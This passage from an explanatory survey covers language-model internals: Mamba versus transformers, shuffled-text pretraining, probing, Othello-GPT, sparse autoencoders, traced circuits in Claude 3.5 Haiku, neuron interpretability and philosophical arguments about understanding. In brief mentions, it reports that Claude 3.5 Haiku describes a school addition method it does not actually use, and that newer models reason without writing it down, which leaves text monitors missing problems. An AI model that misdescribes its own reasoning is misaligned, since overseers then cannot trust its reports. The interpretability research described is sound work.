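The paper's prose swaps the bit counts of Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the arithmetic supports its table, since 69% of 2.36 million bits divided by Frozen-QK's 724,352 trained weights is 2.25 bits per weight. Feed-forward layers therefore matter most for storage, as the experiments on factual recall also suggest. Trained attention helps too, since the standard model has only 9% more trained weights than Frozen-QK but stores about 45% more bits. Because the pairings are arbitrary, the experiment measures memory, not any grasp of meaning. It gives no perplexity for Frozen-MLP, so it is also unclear how well a model with random feed-forward layers would predict text.

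### Models without attention

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, replace attention with a running summary of the text. The model reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. With single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, the update is

hᵢ = aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ uᵢ  yᵢ = cᵢ hᵢ

where uᵢ is the input at position i, hᵢ the state and yᵢ the output. In Mamba, a, b and c depend on the current token, so the content of the text affects what the state keeps. If a stays at 0.9, only 35% of a token's contribution is left after 10 tokens and 0.003% after 100. If a stays at 0.999, 90% is left after 100. Unlike a transformer's cache, the state never grows, so each new token costs the same amount of computation however long the text is.

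In Mamba, token j contributes cᵢ × (aⱼ₊₁ × … × aᵢ) × bⱼ uⱼ to the output at position i. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) explains that c acts as a query and b as a key, with a decay between them. Mamba removes softmax and the stored keys and values, but it still passes information between positions in a way that depends on content. Its success therefore can't show that language models work without such transfers.

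Comparing a transformer with a model that has no attention can show whether what a model learns depends on attention. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model that used the same tokenizer and training text. They described each model's vectors with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, or feature, tends to respond to something specific, such as a digit or a suffix. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

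The best matches between Pythia and Mamba features had an average correlation of 0.74. Comparing Pythia with a second Pythia that had started from different random weights gave an average of 0.76, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the starting point. Even a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia reached only 0.81. Mamba's score may be slightly inflated because it has twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate features. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. Features for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

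The two models also perform induction in similar ways. A transformer uses a previous-token head and an induction head, while Mamba uses its state and a short convolution that mixes the inputs of the last few tokens. In the "waxwing" example, the convolution in layer 17 would combine "w" and "ax" and write the pair into the state at the next token, "wing". At the second "w", the model would retrieve "ax" from the state. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba writes the pair one position late, and they did not quantify how similar the two circuits are.

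If two different mechanisms trained on the same text learn similar features, the features probably come more from the text and the prediction task than from softmax attention. This inference is safest for the simple features, where the match is closest.

### Where attention-free models lag

Mamba models do about as well as transformers on many tests of knowledge, but they are worse at retrieving a specific item from earlier in the text. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced much of this weakness to a few heads. The study used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which Mamba models do unusually badly.

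To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to connect the right option with its label. In Llama 3.1 8B, a "gather" attention head collects each option's contents at the line break that ends it. In the next layer, an "aggregate" head at the final position uses the information collected there to retrieve the letter. Bick and colleagues cut the model to about half its size and then disabled one of these heads. Its MMLU score fell from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while its average on tests of facts and common sense stayed at 39%.

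Two models based on Mamba use the same two steps, but they read less precisely, picking up neighbouring tokens as well, and they need more heads. In the cut-down models, Llama reached 98% of its original score with one aggregate head, while Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86% of its own.

In another experiment, Bick and colleagues built a Mamba version of Llama by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer:

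| Model | Facts and common sense | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 69% | 67% |
| Mamba version | 64% | 33% |
| Mamba version with one Llama head | – | 44% |
| Mamba version with Llama's whole layer 17 | – | 50% |

The Mamba version kept most of the knowledge but lost much of the ability to look things up in the prompt. Bick and colleagues conclude that the gap exists in just a few heads, which is a little too strong, because half the gap remained after the best replacement.

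Hybrid models, which combine the two methods, are now common. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 layers use a recurrent method related to Mamba's and 6 use ordinary attention, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes a design with hundreds of billions of parameters that has one softmax attention layer for every seven recurrent layers. It also cites a comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers did better than either pure design. Such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the layer types. For example, *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter transformer and hybrid also differ in how they rescale vectors, in their activation functions and in whether they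 use a positional encoding.

In hybrid models, the few attention layers handle retrieval. When Bick and colleagues stopped the final position from reading the text through nine attention heads of the hybrid Zamba2-7B, the model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on facts and common sense stayed at about 70%. Attention therefore seems to add precise access to the text at hand. This access matters for tasks that depend on a passage, such as working out who owns what in a story, but a model can learn a great deal about words without it.

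Mamba and transformers also recall facts somewhat differently. Endy and colleagues repeated Geva and colleagues' experiment, in which the last position is stopped from reading certain words. They used 672 facts that GPT-2 and several Mamba models all completed correctly. In every model, blocking the subject impaired recall most consistently in the later middle layers. Blocking the words expressing the relation (such as "is owned by") mattered in GPT-2's early layers but in Mamba's late ones. Most of the information from the subject travelled through the slowly fading parts of Mamba's state, and blocking the quickly fading parts had almost no effect.

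These experiments trace how a fact reaches the output but don't show which weights store it. The storage can't be quite the same as in a transformer, though, because the original Mamba design has no separate feed-forward layers and uses one block both to move information between positions and to transform it.

### Training on shuffled text

A series of experiments seemed to show that word order hardly matters for pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that none stayed in its place. They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on labelled examples of a particular task with the words in normal order. On average, the model pretrained on shuffled text scored only 3.3 points lower in accuracy than one pretrained on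 normal text.

Another version was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency in the whole collection, so the words in a sentence were unrelated to each other. It scored 18 points below the normal model. On these tasks, most of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from which words occur together in a sentence, as the distributional hypothesis would suggest.

A year later, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, tried the same models on harder tests. The table combines results from both papers:

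| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Normal text, no positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% |
| Verb agreement, without fine-tuning | 91.2% | 59.0% | – |
| Filling gaps in news stories (ReCoRD, F1 score) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9% | 55.7% | 52.7% |

The agreement test uses sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". Guessing would score 50%, so the shuffled model had learned very little about agreement. It also did badly on pronouns. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs to know who did the explaining, which English marks by word order.

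The model in the last column was trained on normal text but usually did worse than the shuffled one, because it couldn't detect word order at all, even during fine-tuning. Unlike the DroPE models, RoBERTa has no causal mask, so it can't detect order without a positional encoding. The shuffled model could still learn about order from the fine-tuning examples.

It had also learned something about order before that, because the shuffling was incomplete. Ravishankar and colleagues found three leaks:

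- Sinha and colleagues shuffled words before cutting them into tokens. The pieces of a word like "waxwing" stayed together in the right order, so the model could learn that neighbouring positions belong together.
- In a short sentence, some pairs of neighbouring words end up side by side again by chance.
- Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so even the length of a sentence is a clue to which words go with which positions.

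To check the last point, they trained small models on sentences of randomly drawn words. The position vectors showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell from two words' vectors which word came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% without a positional encoding. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the position vectors are part of the input. A classifier can succeed by reading them, even if the model has learned nothing about English word order.

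Shuffling also does so little damage because word order is often redundant. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to find the most probable order for a scrambled sentence. Scrambling the input lowered scores on nearly all the benchmark tasks, but using the reconstructed order recovered most of the loss. The words "ate", "bone", "dog", "the" and "the" make only one sensible sentence, but "bit", "dog", "man", "the" and "the" make two, and the more probable one may not be what the writer meant.

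Shuffled pretraining indicates that co-occurrence within sentences can teach a model much of what it needs to judge topic, sentiment and similarity of meaning, which are part of inferential competence. Co-occurrence alone can't teach it to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", which requires word order or another marker, such as the case endings of Finnish and Turkish. The experiments also used a model that fills in blanks, so they don't show how much a GPT would learn from shuffled text.

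### How current models read scrambled text

Scrambling the input of a trained model is a different test, because the model has already learned normal word order. The effect depends heavily on the task. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), fully scrambling the words reduced the accuracy of two multilingual models at filling in a missing word by 91% to 98% across five languages. Scrambling the letters within words is less of a problem. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) tested BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, on words like "form" and "from", which become identical when their inner letters are sorted alphabetically. BERT almost always picked the right word from context.

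Large reasoning models can extract an answer from a remarkable jumble. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models write out their reasoning on competition problems, scrambled it, and made each model answer at once:

| Reasoning supplied | OLMo, maths | GPT-OSS, maths | DeepSeek, maths | OLMo, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 91% | 89% | 56% |
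| Lines shuffled | 78% | 91% | 90% | 46% |
| Words shuffled | 78% | 62% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1% | 3% | 16% | 13% |
| None | 0% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

The paper's summary puts the loss from shuffling lines at under half a point in all three subjects tested, but the paper's results for code contradict this. The maths results are real, but they show less about comprehension than they seem to, because the reasoning usually contains the final answer and the model only has to pick the right number out of the shuffled lines. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero, whereas hiding all the letters raised it by 4.7 points. The model can't pick out a program in this way, because a program works only if its parts are in the right order.

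A better test of comprehension changes the order but keeps the meaning. Hindi and Malayalam allow this because speakers often move phrases for emphasis. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged whole phrases in school maths problems in both languages and gave them to six open models. Every model did worse. When the models were instructed to reason step by step, reordering the Hindi problems lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 84% to 74% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 57% to 25%. The models often attached a quantity to the wrong person or thing. Nhayakkat and colleagues used another language model to check that the new questions were still clear and solvable, so part of the drop may come from sentences that people would find awkward too. All six models are also far smaller than the leading chatbots.

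These errors suggest that the models partly relied on a phrase's usual position to infer its grammatical role. A competent reader of Hindi would be able to tell who has what from the case markers. The failure is only partial, since GPT-OSS-20B still solved about three quarters of the rearranged problems.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for such roles inside four language models. People judge two sentences to be similar when they agree on who did what to whom. The models' overall sentence vectors were instead similar when the sentences shared a grammatical structure, and the researchers found little sign of the roles in any subset of the vectors' entries. However, some attention heads reliably tracked who did what to whom, regardless of sentence structure. The models can therefore extract these roles, but this information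 influences their sentence vectors less than it influences people's judgements.

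## Whether internal states represent concepts

A model's internal vectors can contain information that barely affects its output, so finding a feature such as "plural subject" in them isn't enough to show that the model has the concept. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard for language models, under which a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the rest of the model uses that information, and the state can be wrong about the property.

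### Testing for information, use and error

In the worked example of "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" ended up as (1, 1, −1, 0, 0.58, 0.05) after the attention head. To test it for information about the subject's number, a researcher would collect vectors from many sentences, label each one by whether the subject is plural, and train a linear probe on them. The probe learns weights w and a number b, and computes

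score = w · x + b

A positive score means "plural". Suppose training produces w = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and b = 0. The score is then 0.58, so the probe correctly gives "plural". In "The key to the cabinets", the same attention weights would put −0.58 in the fifth slot, and the probe would correctly give "singular".

The training sentences strongly affect what the probe learns. If the subject and the nearest noun always had the same number, the probe could learn to read the third slot, which records the number of the nearest noun, and nobody would notice. Beckmann and Queloz describe the same problem for a probe meant to detect politicians, which may learn to detect politics or just people, depending on the contrasting examples.

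To test whether a model uses the information in a slot, a researcher has to change that information. If the researcher changes only the fifth slot, from 0.58 to −0.58, the feed-forward unit in the example no longer responds, and the probability of "are" falls from 0.97 to 0.24. If the model did not use that slot, the probability would stay the same. In real models the information is more spread out, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons (the hidden units of those layers) were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

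The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose that in "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" the head gives too much weight to "cabinet", and the fifth slot is −0.2. If the slot's function is to record the subject's number, −0.2 is a mistake, and it should lead the model to predict "is" instead of "are". A researcher can run the probe on sentences where the model ranks the wrong verb above the right one. If the probe also gives the wrong number, the slot misrepresented the subject; if it gives the right number, the error occurred later.

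A slot is usually thought to get its function from training, which kept the weights that write the subject's number there because they lowered the loss. But training doesn't always determine a single function. The slot's function may be to record the subject's number, or it may be to record the number of whichever noun the head attended to most. The two descriptions agree on most sentences, but under the second, −0.2 was correct.

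### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to find a representation of a world inside a transformer used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", and it learned to predict moves that were nearly always legal.

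Li compared the model to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two friends call out their moves, and begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find two kinds of seed on the crow's perch, arranged like the discs on their board. When they rearrange some of the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The probe corresponds to looking at the perch. Li and colleagues' probe, a small neural network, misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they trained the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Linear probes did badly, which suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found that the researchers had been using the wrong labels. The model doesn't record whether a disc is black or white. It records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move:

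| Disc | Player to move | Simplified value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | 1 |

No weighted sum of the last column and the player to move gives the disc's colour, so a linear probe for "black" fails. A linear probe for "mine" needs only the last column and works very well.

Both groups also changed the vectors so that the probe read a different owner for one square, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this worked even for boards that no real game could reach. The edited state was wrong about the actual game, and the model made the errors expected of a player with a false picture of the board. All three conditions therefore seem to be met, although the researchers introduced the error themselves.

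In 2024 another group, which included Adam Karvonen, studied how the model works out the board from the moves. They found that it uses many local rules rather than one general procedure for flipping discs. For example, one rule might be that if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just played A4, then B4 now belongs to that player. Such a rule is right in some positions and wrong in others, but the model gets a good answer by adding up many of them.

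Beckmann and Queloz regard Othello-GPT as compelling evidence that a model can track a changing state of affairs. Sceptics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, think a real world model should be compact and should work in situations it wasn't trained for, and a collection of local rules seems to meet neither requirement. The two sides disagree less than it seems. The interventions show that the model's vectors represent the board, however the model computes it. The use of local rules in that computation is still a good reason to expect failures in unusual positions. It is also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots, because a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, while ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

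### Sparse autoencoders

The Othello researchers knew what to look for. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a large language model, so researchers want a method that finds features without labels.

Most such methods assume that a feature is a direction in the space of vectors, and that the feature is stronger the further a vector extends in that direction. Beckmann and Queloz call this the linear representation hypothesis. If every feature's direction had to be at an exact right angle to all the others, a vector of 4,096 numbers could represent only 4,096 features. According to the theory of superposition, models store more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active.

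Beckmann and Queloz repeat an impossible claim that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to one another. For N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of all N² dot products add up to at least N²/d. The average square for two different vectors must therefore be at least about 1/d − 1/N, which here is about 0.01. Angles between 88 and 92 degrees would keep each of these squares below about 0.0012. The general idea that many vectors can be nearly perpendicular still holds in larger spaces, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within one degree of a right angle.

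Sparse autoencoders, which Wang and colleagues used to compare Pythia with Mamba, try to undo the overlap. An autoencoder turns a vector x into feature strengths fₖ and uses these to rebuild x from the directions dₖ:

fₖ = ReLU(eₖ · x + bₖ)  x̂ = Σ fₖ dₖ

Training adjusts e, b and d to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fₖ

The first term penalises a poor copy of x, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

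For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let each eₖ equal dₖ and each bₖ be zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the autoencoder recovers the feature exactly. If the first and second features are both active with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder then finds the right two features but at half their strength, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

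In 2024 Anthropic researchers used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. The researchers checked that this feature reached its highest values only for that bridge, unlike a feature for bridges in general. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every answer, and named it as the highest-calorie item at McDonald's. These experiments test whether the feature carries information about the bridge and whether the model uses that information. They don't settle whether the feature can misrepresent its input, because weak activation on other bridges could be a mistake or could record a real similarity.

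Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the reliability of these autoencoders is still debated. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. For example, an apparent "bridge" feature may not activate for the Golden Gate because another feature already covers it. Some features don't generalise beyond the data used to find them, and others are statistical artefacts. The millions of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are therefore not a count of its concepts, since the number depends partly on the size of the autoencoder the researchers chose.

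### Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku lead to one another, which knowing the features alone doesn't explain. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that uses sparse features. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features increased the activity of which others, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

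One prompt required the capital of the state containing Dallas. As in the Gemma experiments, the model reached "Austin" through features for Texas, and replacing those features changed the answer. When the replacements were features for the Byzantine Empire, the model output "Constantinople". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine the two-step route with a memorised shortcut.

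Another set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The middle of the model used largely the same features for "small" and for "opposite" in all three languages, while language-specific features mattered near the input and the output. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model produced the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt. The experiments on heads that copy whole words also separated a word's meaning from its language.

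The third case was a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". The internal state representing the final word thus affected several words leading up to it, which is hard to explain if each token depends only on which tokens tend to appear next to each other.

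These results are impressive, but they are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last position, but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

### Single neurons reconsidered

Researchers train a second network because they believe single neurons are hard to interpret. In 2023, a rater who studied neurons in a small Anthropic model couldn't form any hypothesis about what the typical neuron represented. An automated study at OpenAI the same year found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

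Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI study, has changed his mind. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written for the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the evidence. Their standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars, which they took to be mixing two unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. On this reading, the neuron represents a shape and responds correctly in both cases. The disagreement is about the neuron's function, and the question of function also made the third condition hard to apply to grammatical number.

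Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix several jobs began with one and expanded from it. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

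*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks like a mixture only when judged by its inputs. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally stood for related concepts.

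Selected neurons can also be used to steer a model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that adding the neurons' output vectors works about as well as steering methods that need training.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied how many neurons matter at once in a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

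The sparsity result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept the same limit of 2.9% and tested 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. The number of neurons still went up:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
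| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, is compatible with these counts but falls far short of explaining a whole model. Even if someone could label every neuron correctly, a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 would depend on 286,000 labelled parts and the connections between them. *Media Monitor* reports similar objections from two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

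Google DeepMind's interpretability team also announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully and toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text will miss more problems.

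One newer method translates vectors into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training. But training rewarded only accurate rebuilding, so a description could help the second copy without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by other methods. Words may also be able to describe only part of a model's processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the representations a model can put into words and reason with flexibly sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

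### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have a kind of understanding. They base their idea of understanding on Wittgenstein's remark about "seeing connections" and divide it into three tiers.

A model has conceptual understanding when one feature connects many appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It understands the state of the world when it connects features in ways that match the facts, for example by linking the bridge to San Francisco, or when it keeps track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. It has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a circuit that produces them.

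Their main illustration of principled understanding is grokking. A network trained on a small set of examples first memorises them and does badly on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises, while measures of its internal complexity fall. In a well-studied case, a small transformer learned addition on a clock face with 113 hours. It ended up placing the numbers around circles and adding their angles, using identities such as

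cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The model no longer needed the table of sums it had memorised. Word counts can't explain why a model would become simpler and more accurate at the same time.

The boundary between the first two tiers is weaker. Beckmann and Queloz put "a cat is a mammal" in the first because it is part of the concept of a cat, and "the bridge is in San Francisco" in the second because it just happens to be true. They describe the same mechanism for both, feed-forward weights that link one feature to others. They say philosophers dispute how sharp this distinction is for people, but it may not exist inside the model.

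Beckmann and Queloz also accept the common view that understanding has to rest on connections that really hold. But training rewards a model for predicting what people write, so predicting a popular mistake can earn as much reward as predicting a fact. The mechanism that associates the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco would associate it with Oakland just as strongly if enough documents did. A defender of the view that models understand can answer that people also learn falsehoods from books, and that a few false beliefs don't cancel someone's understanding of a subject. That answer is weaker for a model that has no way to check claims apart from the text it was trained on.

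Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that this understanding resembles ours. They point to parallel mechanisms, where a model does one task in several ways at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it did this, the model describes the standard school method of carrying the one. The transformer trained on variable assignments likewise learned to follow the chain but kept its earlier shortcut of answering from the first line. A model can have a principled circuit for a task and still get some of its right answers from a cruder method, so finding the circuit doesn't establish that the model relies on it in a given case.

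### Tacit knowledge

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) avoids the word "understanding" and asks whether models know rules and facts. A traditional expert system knows them explicitly, because its programmers wrote them into a database that it uses. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers conform to the rule that cats have pointy ears, but also to the rule that cats have slit pupils. The two rules could give different answers for a picture of a pointy-eared dog.

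A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, if it contains no written rule but does contain a structure that causes it to behave as the rule describes. Davies set three constraints on such systems. Semantic description requires that their internal states can be described in terms of what they mean. Syntactic structure requires that inputs the rule treats alike share some property that the mechanism can respond to. Causal systematicity requires that one common mechanism handle all the cases that fall under the rule. Davies thought that neural networks, or at least any but the simplest, would not meet these constraints. Budding adapts the constraints to transformers and argues that transformers can meet them, with preliminary evidence that some do.

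Evidence that internal states represent concepts comes from fact editing. After researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If one edit changes many related answers, those answers presumably depended on a common structure.

This example looks weaker when edited models are tested with negation and true-or-false statements, because many edits changed an answer without changing how the model used the fact elsewhere. Shone and Dunlap found neurons that stand for related concepts, which supports a semantic description, but they had to change many of these neurons, which leaves open whether a single mechanism is responsible. Subject–verb agreement may be a better example of a represented concept than any fact about Paris, because the same hundred or so neurons control the choice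 of verb form across many sentences.

Davies's notion also suits grammar better than factual knowledge because speakers follow rules of agreement that they can't state and use only for speaking, so nobody expects this knowledge to combine with the rest of what they know. By contrast, someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can deny that Lyon is the capital, work out where the French parliament probably meets, and notice when a map marks the wrong capital. A structure that only produces "Paris" in the right places could satisfy all three constraints without providing these abilities.

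## What the architecture implies about meaning

The fact that language models predict the next token doesn't show that they can't grasp meaning, though people often argue that it does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls this argument a redescription fallacy and compares it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. The description of the piano is accurate, but ruling out harmony would require evidence that hammers and strings can't produce it however they are arranged.

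### When two explanations compete

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a low-level explanation to replace an explanation in mental terms. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the low-level explanation must be better.

Many such arguments fail the first condition. Thirst and the firing of neurons can both explain why someone reaches for a glass. Similarly, the multiplications inside a model don't compete with the claim that it chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, because they are how it does so. A competing explanation would be that the model matches the verb to the nearest noun, since that rule would produce different verbs in some sentences. Grzankowski and colleagues' example of competition is a model that reports conscious experiences. Its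 training on human reports of experience may fully explain what it writes, leaving nothing for the experiences themselves to explain.

Simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only when the two are otherwise equally good. The explanation "it predicts the next token" fits any output a model could produce, so we can't use it to predict a particular output. The claim that a model can work out what people believe is more informative and easier to prove wrong, because it implies that the model will solve new puzzles about people's beliefs.

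Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but this doesn't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. They also ask why a sceptic would say that a model only predicts tokens when, at a still lower level, it only multiplies numbers. If the reason is that developers optimised the model for prediction, then post-training should count too, since it optimises whole answers. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it for children. This is a good reply to the claim that models only predict tokens. It establishes what assistants are for, but doesn't show how competent they are.

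A stronger sceptical argument would identify something in the transformer's structure that prevents it from processing language as people do.

### Klein's argument from format

In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) makes such an argument. He accepts that the redescription fallacy is a fallacy and argues instead from format, the way a system organises information. A photograph of a family tree contains the same information as a tree in a computer program, but only the program's version lets the computer follow a branch or attach a new one.

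Klein sorts formats into three families:

| Family | Example | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear | Set | No order |
| Linear | List | A single order |
| Supralinear | Tree, graph | More than a single order |

The argument then has four steps:

1. Human language processing needs supralinear formats. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, a tree can group "to the cabinet" under "keys", so that "are" connects to the right noun.
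2. The changes that leave a computation unaffected are evidence of its format. If a system treats its items the same way in any order, its format has no order.
3. A transformer without a mask is equivariant, so Klein compares its residual stream to a bag of Scrabble tiles. The causal mask adds an order, because earlier positions never depend on later ones. But this prefix property, which Klein calls substring invariance, seems to leave no room for anything richer than a list.
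4. Transformers therefore don't process language as people do. They model the corpus, the body of text that people have written, and not the human capacity that produced it.

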